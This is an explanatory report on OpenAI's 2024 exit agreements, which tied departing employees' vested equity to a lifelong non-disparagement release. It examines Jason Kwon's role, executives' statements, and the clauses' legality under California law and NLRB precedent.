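# Jason Kwon and OpenAI's 2024 Exit Agreements: Vested Equity, Non-Disparagement and the Dispute over Responsibility

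## What the exit documents said and how they became public

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was telling departing employees to accept a lifelong ban on disparaging it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's leaders apologised and said the company had never taken back such equity. Who was responsible remained in dispute, and much of that argument concerns Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer and former general counsel, whose name appears at the bottom of the letters that set out the condition.

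Kwon is a lawyer who has also worked as a software engineer and product manager. According to *Jason Kwon*, a short biography from Stanford Law School, he has a law degree from Berkeley and worked as an associate at the law firm Goodwin, assistant general counsel at the investment firm Khosla Ventures, and general counsel of Y Combinator Continuity, an investment fund. Legal Dive, a trade publication for in-house lawyers, reports that he was also general counsel of ZeroDown, a property start-up, and became general counsel of OpenAI in 2021. Observer reports that he was promoted to chief strategy officer in July 2023. Bloomberg Law's *‘Supercool’* (2023) reported that his deputy, Che Chang, took over as the company's top lawyer that month.

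By Kwon's own account, the equity provision dated back to 2019, about two years before he became general counsel. OpenAI executed the main contract governing the equity in April 2023, while he held that post. The letters with his name on them went out in 2024 and identified him as general counsel, though he had given up that title the previous July. He may still have overseen the legal department. The Stanford biography lists both legal and people (human resources) among the areas he oversees as chief strategy officer, and GASA's *Jason Kwon*, a speaker profile from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, also lists legal. Neither profile establishes what he oversaw in the spring of 2024.

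### Units, vesting and the difficulty of selling

OpenAI paid its staff partly in salary and partly in Profit Participation Units, or units. A unit was a claim on future profits, not an ordinary share, and many employees expected units to make up the larger part of their earnings. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April 2023 (the Aestas agreement), set the rules for units. Aestas, LLC was a holding company, and employees held their units through a second company, Aestas Management Company, LLC. The agreement applied its rules on leaving and selling to the individuals who held units through that second company. Its front page carries a warning that Aestas might never make a profit and had no obligation to try.

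Employees earned units by staying, a process known as vesting. Under section 7.5(b), nothing vested until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant did. The rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years, unless the company had agreed a different schedule with the employee. Anyone who left lost the unvested part, which is normal in the industry. People in technology companies regard the vested part as theirs, much like salary already paid.

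Google employees can sell their Google stock on any trading day, but holders of vested OpenAI units needed the company's consent to transfer them. The practical way to turn units into cash was a tender offer, a sale that a private company organises, in which holders may sell to buyers it has approved. OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion in May 2024, so a place in the next tender offer could be worth millions of dollars to one person, and exclusion could leave that person with valuable units and no practical way to sell them.

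Former employees could still have trouble selling their shares after the 2024 dispute. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who had left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 in shares. He could not sell them until the company went public and a further waiting period for insiders passed. He advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they were eligible. Ho's complaint is unrelated to exit agreements, but it shows how much former employees depend on access to a buyer.

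### The Vox report and Kokotajlo's refusal

On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, resigned immediately afterwards with a two-word post. Their team worked on how to control future, more capable AI systems. Fortune (2024) grouped their departures with those of other safety staff, including William Saunders earlier in the year and Daniel Kokotajlo in April. A few days later, Leike said he feared that OpenAI had moved away from a culture of safety, but most of the others said very little about why they had left.

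On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper offered a reason for former employees' silence. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) wrote that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. She said it barred them for life from criticising the company and made it a breach even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Piper granted that confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but said it was unusual to tie vested equity to one. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone did not sign a release. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity.

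Piper could name one person who had refused, Kokotajlo. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit, he said, after losing confidence that it would act responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. In a comment on *simeon c's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he wrote that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining but had taken on no new obligations when he left. He put the equity he thought he had given up at about 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives its value as roughly $2 million.

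Before the end of May, Kokotajlo confirmed that he still held his vested equity. The contract gave departing employees 60 days to sign, so the deadline for someone who left in April was 31 May at the earliest, and by then OpenAI had publicly renounced the provision. That he kept his equity is therefore rather weak evidence of what the company would have done without public scrutiny, though his case is good evidence of what a departing employee believed a refusal would cost.

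The documents became public on 22 May, when Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of leaked pages, and reproduced the most important ones. The next day it added three versions of the exit documents, which showed that the wording was not the same for everyone.

### The Aestas agreement

Section 7.5(c), the provision at the centre of the affair, required a holder of units who became a "Withdrawn Member" to sign and deliver a general release within 60 days. The release covered all claims against the company and its other members up to the time of withdrawal. If the holder did not sign in time, the agreement cancelled their units, backdated to the day of withdrawal. Their capital account (the running balance of their stake) also went to zero, and they had to repay any distributions received since that day. Section 7.5(c) did not limit these terms to unvested units, which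 section 7.5(a) had already dealt with.

A general release of claims is a common agreement in which one side gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened. Section 7.5(c) made the "form and substance" of the release subject to the company's approval, but the company could not use it to reduce a departing employee's rights to indemnification or to certain distributions wrongly withheld before the departure, or any rights arising from acts or omissions after it. An employee who read this passage on joining would have had good reason to expect a waiver of past claims.

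Section 7.5(d) gave the company a second way to reduce units to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". Vox described this power as covering any employee whom the company terminates, but the text limits it to people removed from membership on one of three grounds. Two are technical and concern improper admission or false representations, and too many people having an interest in one holding. The third applied if "Cause" existed or if the company had determined in good faith that keeping the person on undiminished terms would be materially adverse to its interests. The end of someone's employment was a separate ground for removal and did not trigger 7.5(d). Still, "materially adverse" is a broad phrase, and a former employee could fear that it covered public criticism.

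Two further sections left vested units in place but gave the company control over what they were worth to their holder. Section 7.8(g) let it buy out a leaver at any time, without giving a reason, for cash equal to fair market value. This would end the holder's share in any later growth, though a forced sale at a fair price is not a clawback, the taking back of something already earned. Section 7.9 let the manager of Aestas, a company called OpenAI GP, LLC, decide when a tender offer took place, at what price, how many units could be sold and which holders could take part. The section does not require leavers and current staff to be treated alike. Control over tender offers was probably the most useful of all these powers to a company that wanted leverage over its former employees, because the company could use it without cancelling any units.

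### The separation letter

After resigning, an employee first received a separation letter confirming the departure. The version in the published exit documents (OpenAI, 2024) mostly covers routine matters such as final pay, health insurance, and the return of laptops and key cards. One sentence stated that anyone with vested units had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep them. It cited section 4 of the Unit Grant Agreements, the individual contracts under which employees had received their units.

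In the letter's next paragraph, the manager declared the recipient a "Withdrawn Member" as of the last day of employment. Under the Aestas agreement, resigning from a job did not by itself end a person's membership, but it gave the company the option of requiring withdrawal. On the face of the two documents, then, the letter itself put recipients into the category to which the 60-day rule applied, rather than just reminding them of the rule. Kwon's signature block, for OpenAI GP, LLC, is at the bottom.

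The letter contained no mention of disparagement. Like section 7.5(c), it referred only to a release of claims.

### The general release

The contract that departing employees then had to sign was headed "General Release", and much of it was a release of claims. In paragraph 6, the employee gave up every claim arising from conduct on or before the date of signing, including claims under a long list of statutes, with the usual exception for claims that nobody can legally waive. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was the named signatory for the company.

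Contracts generally require each side to give the other something of value, called consideration. When an employee signs away claims, the employer commonly gives severance pay. In Paragraph 1 of its release, OpenAI offered only that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", which was equity the employee had already earned.

Paragraph 10 required the departing employee to keep the terms of the release and the amount of any settlement confidential "now and forever". It made exceptions for telling a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family, and for disclosures required by law, rights protected by the National Labor Relations Act (the main US statute on collective action by workers) and information about sexual harassment. Piper's first article said that merely acknowledging the agreement was a violation. Paragraph 10 covered the terms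 and the amount and did not expressly forbid admitting that an agreement existed, though a cautious signatory might have avoided doing so anyway.

In paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, staff, investors and affiliates. The clause had no end date, and OpenAI made no matching promise. It covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so it did not ban all criticism. It also made exceptions for rights protected under labour law and for compliance with laws, courts and government agencies. Paragraph 5 separately preserved the right to file charges with an agency or give it information, but not to collect money as a result. A former researcher could therefore have answered a regulator's questions, but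 explaining to a newspaper why the company's safety work was inadequate would have been far riskier.

The release went further than the early press summaries suggested, because paragraph 12 required departing employees to keep proprietary information secret. Its examples of such information included staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies", so a former employee who never disparaged OpenAI could still have broken the agreement by describing how the company worked.

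Paragraph 11 tied all this to the equity. A breach of the confidentiality or non-disparagement duties exposed the leaver to damages and a court order, and if OpenAI established the breach it could recover anything it had provided under the release, "including without limitation any equity interests", plus its legal fees. The word "establishes" matters here. Forfeiture after signing was not automatic: the release sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, and OpenAI would have had to prove its case there. (The same paragraph refers to non-competition duties set out in the agreement, although no paragraph imposes one, which suggests a form assembled from older templates.)

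Paragraph 24 of OpenAI's release form made the release void unless the employee signed it within seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60 days to deliver a release.

### The gap between the contracts

The dispute centers on a difference between these documents. The Aestas agreement made vested units conditional on a release of past claims. The exit document that OpenAI gave departing employees contained that release and also permanently restricted what they could say.

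OpenAI's best textual argument is that section 7.5(c) let it decide what form and substance of release were acceptable. But if that meant it could add any promise it wanted, it could have made the terms as harsh as it liked, and employees would have kept their vested units only at its discretion. The more natural reading is that OpenAI could settle the wording of a release but could not demand anything else. On that reading, a departing employee could have offered a plain waiver of claims and kept the units without promising silence. Few people would have worked this out in seven days, and even fewer would have risked most of their savings on it.

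### A hypothetical leaver

To illustrate the stakes with invented figures, suppose OpenAI grants an employee 480 units and the employee resigns after 30 months. A quarter of the grant, 120 units, vested at the end of the first year. The remaining 360 vest at 10 a month over three years, so another 180 vested over the next 18 months. The employee has 300 vested units and loses the other 180. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, the vested units are worth $1.5 million.

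If the departing employee signs within the week, they keep the 300 units. They can sell the units only if the manager lets them join a tender offer or OpenAI chooses to buy the units back, which would cost it $1.5 million at the assumed price. The duty not to disparage continues whether or not they sell the units.

If the leaver refuses and delivers no other release, section 7.5(c) reduces the 300 units to zero after 60 days, and the leaver loses the $1.5 million. If OpenAI declines to enforce that section, the leaver keeps the 300 units but has no right to take part in any tender offer.

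Suppose the leaver signs, and two years later publishes an essay attacking the company's conduct. OpenAI can take the matter to arbitration. If it proves that the essay was reasonably calculated to harm its reputation, and no exception applies, it can seek the return of the 300 units, along with damages and legal fees. The leaver's potential loss grows with the unit price. If the price has doubled by then, the leaver could lose units worth $3 million.

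## OpenAI's account: an old clause, never used, for which Kwon took blame

OpenAI responded that no former employee had ever lost vested equity under the clause. Its leaders made their case piecemeal over about a week in May 2024, but their statements together form a coherent defence. They said that the clause was old and senior leaders had missed it, and that staff had found it before any journalist wrote about it and were already replacing the paperwork. The leaders also accepted responsibility and apologised.

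### What OpenAI's leaders said, 17 to 23 May

OpenAI first responded after Vox published its article on Friday 17 May, when a spokesperson promised that the company would not cancel people's vested equity if they did not sign a release. People close to OpenAI told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

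Altman posted the next afternoon, and the newsletter thezvi reproduced his full text in *OpenAI*. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed anything back and added that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said should never have been there. He wrote "this is on me" and "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said "the team" had been fixing the standard exit paperwork for "the past month or so", and that any worried former employee who had signed could contact him. IT Brew's *Sam Altman 'genuinely embarrassed' by OpenAI's ultra-restrictive NDAs* reports that a spokesperson initially said the post was the extent of the company's statement.

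Kwon also wrote to staff, in a message leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me."

On Wednesday 22 May, Kwon, Altman and Lightcap, the three executives named on the documents, took questions about the agreements at OpenAI's weekly staff meeting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) bases its account of the meeting on one unnamed person and does not include the executives' answers about the agreements.

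Kwon's public apology appeared the same day, in Vox's second article. Vox had asked OpenAI how clauses about taking back equity got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon instead said the company was sorry for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" and had been working to fix the problem "as quickly as possible". In a longer statement to Vox under the company's name, OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

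### The 2019 clause

A comment from a former employee supports Kwon's date fairly well. It was posted on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which asked former staff to declare whether they were still under such agreements. The commenter had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a non-profit, so they had no equity and their exit agreement contained no threat to take any. They added that the threat applied only to "post-2019 employees".

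A unit grant that Piper posted online also suggests that the rule predates the Aestas agreement. The grant has the same 60-day rule and cites the same section number, 7.5(c), but it refers to a "Partnership" and a "Withdrawn Limited Partner" where the Aestas agreement refers to a company and a "Withdrawn Member". Whoever drafted the Aestas agreement in 2023 probably carried the rule over from an earlier partnership agreement.

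Neither Altman nor Kwon used the word "oversight" in these statements, but Kwon's "catch" implies one, and a fairly innocent history is possible. According to the *Canaries* post, OpenAI had been asking departing employees for a lifelong non-disparagement promise since at least 2017, before it had any equity to threaten. When it began granting units, its lawyers added a requirement to sign a release of claims, which is an ordinary request for a company to make. Staff who handled departures already had an exit agreement they could use as the release, and it happened to contain the non-disparagement promise. On this version, nobody ever decided to penalise people for criticising the company. No one at OpenAI has publicly given an account this detailed, but it is probably the best case for calling the arrangement a mistake.

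The general release made vested units both the payment for signing and something OpenAI could recover after a breach. The commenter's 2017 agreement had no such threat. At some point, then, someone tied equity to silence, and it is hard to see how a drafter could do that by accident. That person need not have been an executive, and if it happened in 2019 it was not Kwon, who came later. But each later use of the clause makes its age a weaker excuse, and OpenAI adopted the 60-day rule afresh in April 2023, when Kwon was general counsel.

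### What had changed before the story broke

Altman's "past month or so" and Kwon's "~month ago" both place the discovery around 20 April. Neither man named the team, though it was presumably the lawyers, perhaps with the people who handled departures. Kokotajlo had resigned by 18 April, and his refusal to sign may well have prompted somebody to reread the paperwork, but neither Altman nor Kwon said so.

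Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, gives a different chronology in *OpenAI Fallout*. He writes that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February and begun updating its documents in April. The source of the February date is unclear. If correct, it would make the company's position worse, because Piper had obtained exit papers dated 29 April that still contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause.

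By Kwon's dating, those papers came only a week or two after OpenAI caught the problem. That is not much time to replace a legal form, especially one tied to individual unit grants and the Aestas agreement. But OpenAI did not need a new form to stop using the old one. It could have sent staff a single email telling them to stop warning departing employees about their equity while the lawyers worked on a replacement. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the February date, arguing that two months was more than enough time to stop the pressure and tell employees where they stood.

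Altman said the team was already revising "the standard exit paperwork", which would have helped people who had not yet left. He then said that if former employees who had already signed were worried, "we'll fix that too". This reads like a new offer, made the day after the article, rather than part of an existing plan.

OpenAI does not seem to have published any revised form or instruction to staff from before 17 May. In its statement to Vox, it described removing the non-disparagement clause as something it was doing now. Altman and Kwon may well have been truthful about work in progress, and a draft may have existed, but there is no sign that anyone who left before the article benefited from it.

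### The claim that OpenAI never cancelled vested equity

The claim that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity is the best-supported part of its defence. The spokesperson and Altman both made it in May, and OpenAI repeated it in its message to former employees on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's statement that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". The claim is very likely true, because a single counterexample would have disproved it and Vox, which had leaked documents and sources among former staff, did not report one.

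The fact that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity is weaker evidence than it seems of what the company would have done to someone who refused to sign. A person close to the company told Piper that before Kokotajlo they did not know "of a single person who hasn't signed", because OpenAI "did in fact threaten you had to sign". If everyone signed, there would have been no cancellations whether or not OpenAI was willing to carry out the threat.

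In its longer statement to Vox, OpenAI partly answered this objection. It said it had not taken vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people had refused and kept their units. That may be true, but OpenAI did not say how many. The *Canaries* post lists three former employees besides Kokotajlo who were not under the agreement, but it does not separate those who declined to sign from those whom OpenAI never asked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, also turned down the exit documents, along with equity worth close to $1 million, but his case does not bear on the claim because OpenAI had dismissed him in April 2024, just before any of that equity vested.

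Kokotajlo's own experience is stronger evidence. In a statement of 4 June, reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI both made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He told the company that he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical. By his account, it accepted his decision, and he left believing the equity was gone. If OpenAI's real policy was to let people keep their vested equity whether or not they signed, this was the obvious time to tell him.

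OpenAI could also pressure departing employees without cancelling their vested equity. Vox described a former employee who declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. In later documents, the company warned him that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could have carried out that threat and still truthfully said that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. When Vox asked whether the company had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That answer covers people who join a competitor but not people who refuse to sign.

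The case that the threat to equity got people to sign is much stronger than the case that it kept them silent afterwards. One signatory, commenting under the *Canaries* post, was fairly sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity, and could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. They thought criticism was discouraged more by ordinary confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power over researchers and the wish to look neutral. Another former employee argued that enforcing the agreement would have looked so bad for OpenAI that its effect depended mainly on how constrained each person felt, and that some signatories may not even have noticed the non-disparagement clause. These accounts are not a representative sample, since those who felt most constrained would be the least likely to comment publicly, but they do count against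 the idea that the threat explains all of the silence.

Altman's later wording was more exact than the company's first statement. On 1 August he wrote that in May OpenAI had voided provisions giving it "the right (although it was never used)" to cancel vested equity, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald. If OpenAI held that right until May, Piper's sources had good reason to see the spokesperson's promise as a change of policy.

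### What Altman and Kwon accepted blame for

Altman and Kwon both used the words "on me". Altman took the blame for not knowing, and Kwon for how long the company had taken to notice. Both admitted a failure of supervision, which is a real admission from a senior executive, but neither admitted to having decided anything.

Kwon's internal message was generous in that he took responsibility for the whole period he called "this long", which began before he was general counsel. But he wrote as if the clause were an error that no one had noticed. If people at OpenAI already knew what the clause did and relied on it when dealing with departing employees, the delay in catching it was not the main thing that needed an apology.

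Kwon also did not say, in the two sentences Vox quoted, that he had been unaware of the provision, whereas Altman said outright that he had not known about it. Vox treated both men as claiming ignorance. In Kwon's case that is an inference, though a natural one from the word "catch".

Kwon's public apology was vaguer than his statement to his staff. He wrote "we" throughout and regretted the distress that former colleagues had suffered, but he left out the 2019 date, the discovery in April and his own part in the delay. OpenAI went further even in its unsigned statement, where it conceded that the language did not reflect the company's values and that the change was late. Kwon may have held back because he is a lawyer, and lawyers are usually wary of public admissions while former employees might still sue. As published, neither his apology nor his statement to staff identified who wrote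 the clause or who approved its use.

Kwon's next known written statement on the subject came on 31 July, in reply to five senators who had questioned Altman about safety and the treatment of employees. The Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* cites the Vox reporting in a footnote. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwon's reply included a pledge not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except where they were mutual. The reply dealt with the company's current policy and not with how the old one had come about. No interview with Kwon from 2025 or 2026 appears to explain that either, though he may have said more in court testimony.

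## The critics' account: signatures, deadlines and the duty of the legal team

Critics of OpenAI's account point first to the executives' signatures. In her second Vox article, on 22 May 2024, Piper wrote that it was hard to understand how executives could have signed documents that set out ways to take back equity, and letters that threatened to do so, without realising what was happening. She also described emails in which staff pressed departing employees to sign quickly. If the emails are representative, some people at OpenAI knew about the clause and were using it.

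### Who signed what

Four people's names appear on OpenAI's side of the three published documents.

| Document | Names for OpenAI | Were vested units at stake? | Non-disparagement clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Altman | Yes, unless the holder delivered a release within 60 days | None in the published pages |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon and Kwon | Yes, on the same condition | No |
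| General release, 2024 | Lightcap | Yes, as payment for signing and as something OpenAI could recover after a breach | Yes |

Only the release, which had Lightcap's name on it, required departing employees to stop criticising the company to keep their vested equity. The document Altman signed and the one Kwon signed both allowed departing employees to lose vested units, but neither included that condition.

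Piper found that all three signatures at the end of OpenAI's Aestas agreement were Altman's. He signed once for the manager, OpenAI GP, and twice for the members, the holders on the other side of the contract. OpenAI GP could sign for them because it was also their attorney-in-fact.

The separation letter came from Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, who had left the company by the time Vox published it. Kwon's name is below hers, under the words "Received and Acknowledged by", for OpenAI GP. His signature probably served a legal purpose, since an officer of the manager presumably had to sign for the "Withdrawn Member" declaration to be valid.

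### Seven days to sign

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied in the spring of 2024 that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When another employee asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was "true for everyone", and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

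Neither reply, as Vox quoted them, explained that the equity was at risk only after 60 days. A departing employee who missed the shorter deadline could therefore still have delivered a release later, if OpenAI would accept one. The second reply is also hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody had noticed the clause, since its writer plainly knew about the condition and took it to be settled policy.

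OpenAI stopped warning the former employee who consulted a lawyer that their units could be cancelled, and instead threatened to exclude them from future tender offers. The new documents described signing as "required by company policy" and extended the exclusion to any "other liquidity opportunities". Piper was struck that OpenAI had moved to a different position instead of defending the legality of its original one.

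This is probably the most damaging evidence against the explanation that it was all a mistake. A company can send out an old form for years without thinking about it, but it is much harder to believe that nobody thought about a new threat to a man who had just hired a lawyer. Somebody had to decide to make it, and a company's lawyers would normally be involved in that decision. But Vox could not establish who authorised the threat, and no published document connects Kwon with it.

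The dates of the emails matter because Kwon wrote that the problem was noticed around 20 April. Vox dated the first email only to "this spring" and gave no date for the second or for the tender-offer threat. If OpenAI sent all of them before 20 April, they are compatible with Kwon's message, since the people handling departures would have been following old instructions that the lawyers had not yet looked at. If any went out afterwards, the company was still pressing people to sign terms it already knew to be wrong. The exit papers of 29 April show that the old form was still in use after the problem was noticed, but they don't show whether anyone was still sending warnings by email.

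### The argument against Kwon

Piper aimed her criticism at the leadership as a whole and did not set it out formally. Applied to Kwon, it would run roughly like this:

1. The separation letters told departing employees plainly that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units.
2. Kwon's name is on the letters.
3. A general counsel answers for a company's standard contracts.
4. So either Kwon knew about the condition, and his talk of a late catch was untrue, or he did not know and had failed in his duty.

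The letter in OpenAI's published exit documents was clear about the 60-day condition. But it mentioned only a release of claims, which the company would provide "if applicable", so the person signing the letter could have done so without seeing the release and assumed it was an ordinary waiver. The letter is therefore good evidence that Kwon had notice of the threat to equity, but poor evidence that he had notice of the non-disparagement clause.

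How much this hurts him depends on what he meant by "catch". The provision he described to staff had been in place since 2019, which fits the rule about cancelling units. If he meant that rule, departing employees had already been receiving letters with his name on them that stated it, and it is hard to see what was left to discover. If he meant how the rule worked with the non-disparagement clause, the letters are consistent with what he said.

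A signature commits the company, but it does not prove that the signer knew what the document said. People, perhaps executives especially, sign things they have not read. Gizmodo took the leaked documents to suggest that Altman did know about the threat to equity, but he could at least say that the cancellation rule was on page 51 of a long and technical contract. Kwon has less of an excuse, because his letter was about two pages long and he is a lawyer. But it was a form letter sent whenever someone resigned, and no published record shows whether he signed each copy himself or let staff apply his signature.

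Kwon's job title on the letter helps date the form. The letter refers to company agreements dated 2023, and the Aestas agreement dates from April of that year. It also calls Kwon general counsel, a post he gave up in July. The simplest explanation is that someone updated the form between April and July 2023 and nobody corrected the title afterwards. (He may instead have kept the title at OpenAI GP, which was a separate company.) Either way, the reference to 2023 agreements shows that the letter was not simply left over from 2019. Whoever added that reference was working one paragraph above the 60-day condition, and either kept the condition or added it. That person may not have been Kwon, but if the simplest explanation is right, he ran the legal department at the time.

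The premise about a general counsel's duty is sound for the period when Kwon held the post. No general counsel reads every form, but they should either know a contract that decides whether people keep millions of dollars or have knowingly delegated it. The premise is weaker for 2024, when Che Chang had been the company's top lawyer for months, though Kwon did not use that defence.

The argument overlooks the possibility that Kwon may have known about the 60-day condition all along, thought it normal, and never checked what terms OpenAI was including in the "release". In that case he was neither ignorant of the rule nor lying about the discovery. This is a weak defence, because he still failed to check, and reading the release would have been enough to correct that. The charge of neglect therefore holds up, and Kwon has more or less conceded it. The charge of dishonesty needs evidence that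 nobody has published, such as a draft with his comments or an email in which he approved the tender-offer threat.

### Whether the terms were lawful

Piper spoke to four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". That description does not settle whether OpenAI could have enforced the contract.

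One difficulty is that letting people keep units they have already earned does not normally count as something given in return for a new promise. OpenAI could reply that the units were never wholly theirs, because employees had accepted them on condition that they would sign a release when they left. This argument is fairly strong for the waiver of past claims, which the condition covered, but weak for the non-disparagement clause.

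Under federal law, older workers can waive age-discrimination claims only if they receive something of value to which they were not already entitled, at least 21 days to consider the waiver and at least seven days to revoke it, according to Shouse Law Group, a California law firm. Departing employees who signed OpenAI's release gave up these claims along with many others, but they had only seven days to sign and no stated right to revoke. (Paragraph 2 mentions "non-revocation", which may be left over from a form that included that right.) OpenAI may have used a different version for older staff. Even if it did not, a faulty age waiver would not have freed anyone from the duty not to disparage, because paragraph 18 kept the rest of the contract in force if any one part was invalid.

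State law was probably a bigger problem. Under California Government Code § 12964.5, an employer may not use a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If a non-disparagement clause restricts what a departing employee can disclose about workplace conditions, the employer must include a prescribed sentence, or something close to it, stating that nothing in the agreement prevents the employee from discussing harassment, discrimination or other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. A clause that breaks this rule is unenforceable. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to Californian employment law, describes the same requirement and adds that employers may still ask for a general release of claims.

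OpenAI's published release does not contain the prescribed sentence, and none of its exceptions clearly covers a former employee who tells a reporter about racial discrimination or suspected fraud. OpenAI could argue that the exception in paragraph 14 for "protected rights" that an employee cannot waive amounted to the same thing. But employees would have had to know what those rights were, and the sentence is presumably prescribed so that they don't have to research them. This omission alone probably made the non-disparagement clause unenforceable.

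Most of what OpenAI's safety researchers might have wanted to criticise was not illegal, and the California rule gives no right to complain publicly that a company is moving too fast. But if the missing sentence made the whole non-disparagement clause unenforceable, the clause could not have stopped such criticism. The separate duty to protect proprietary information would still have applied, since the statute lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

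The seven-day deadline is less clearly a violation. California requires a reasonable period of at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and seven calendar days normally include exactly five. A public holiday would have made the period too short. One could also argue that the legal minimum was not reasonable for a complex contract with so much money at stake, but OpenAI could have contested this.

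The legislature amended this section in 2021, the year Kwon became general counsel. Checking standard forms against changes in employment law is routine work for a legal department, so the missing sentence is better evidence of neglect than the signatures are, though it does not show which lawyer should have added it.

### The federal labour ruling

In 2023, while Kwon was still general counsel, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, ruled on similar clauses in *McLaren Macomb*, 372 NLRB No. 58. A hospital had offered severance pay to workers who agreed to keep the terms confidential and not to harm its image. The law firm Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) explains that the board found the offer itself unlawful because such broad terms tended to deter employees from using their right to act together over pay and working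 conditions.

OpenAI's release would not necessarily have failed the same test. The hospital's offer went to workers who were not supervisors (JD Supra, 2023). A researcher who managed nobody could plausibly have relied on the ruling, but the Act might not have covered a team leader at all. OpenAI had also included an exception for rights under the Act. In May 2026, according to Venable, a judge at the board rejected a clause in the *Detrex* case that had neither a time limit nor an adequate exception for protected speech. OpenAI's clause had no time limit either, and the board would have had to decide whether its exception was enough. Even a ruling against OpenAI would have protected talk about pay and conditions more securely than warnings about the dangers of AI.

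The precedent still appears to be in force in early December 2026, but it is at some risk of being overturned. The board applied it in April in *Prime Communications*, although two members wrote that they were open to reconsidering it, which would take three votes. NLRB's *James R. Macy Sworn in as Board Member* (2026) records that a new member joined on 17 August. He gave the Republicans a third seat. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) reports that the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked it in *Valley Radiology* to overturn the precedent. On 23 September the new majority overturned a different precedent, which Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) shows was about disciplining employees for misconduct.

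If *McLaren Macomb* is overturned, the board may return to its earlier approach, which allowed clauses like these unless the employer had also acted coercively or unlawfully. Former OpenAI employees could still argue that threatening their earned equity was coercive. A reversal also would not change what OpenAI's lawyers should have considered in spring 2024, when the ruling bound the board's judges.

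### Markov's declaration and later evidence

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit documents. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented 15 former employees, told Gazetteer SF that he was examining "every legal option", including suing the company. In April 2025 he went to court for 12 former employees, but as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission.

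Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that the filing included a three-page declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. Futurism reports that Altman told a staff meeting he had not known about the clause, and that Vox then published the documents with his signature.

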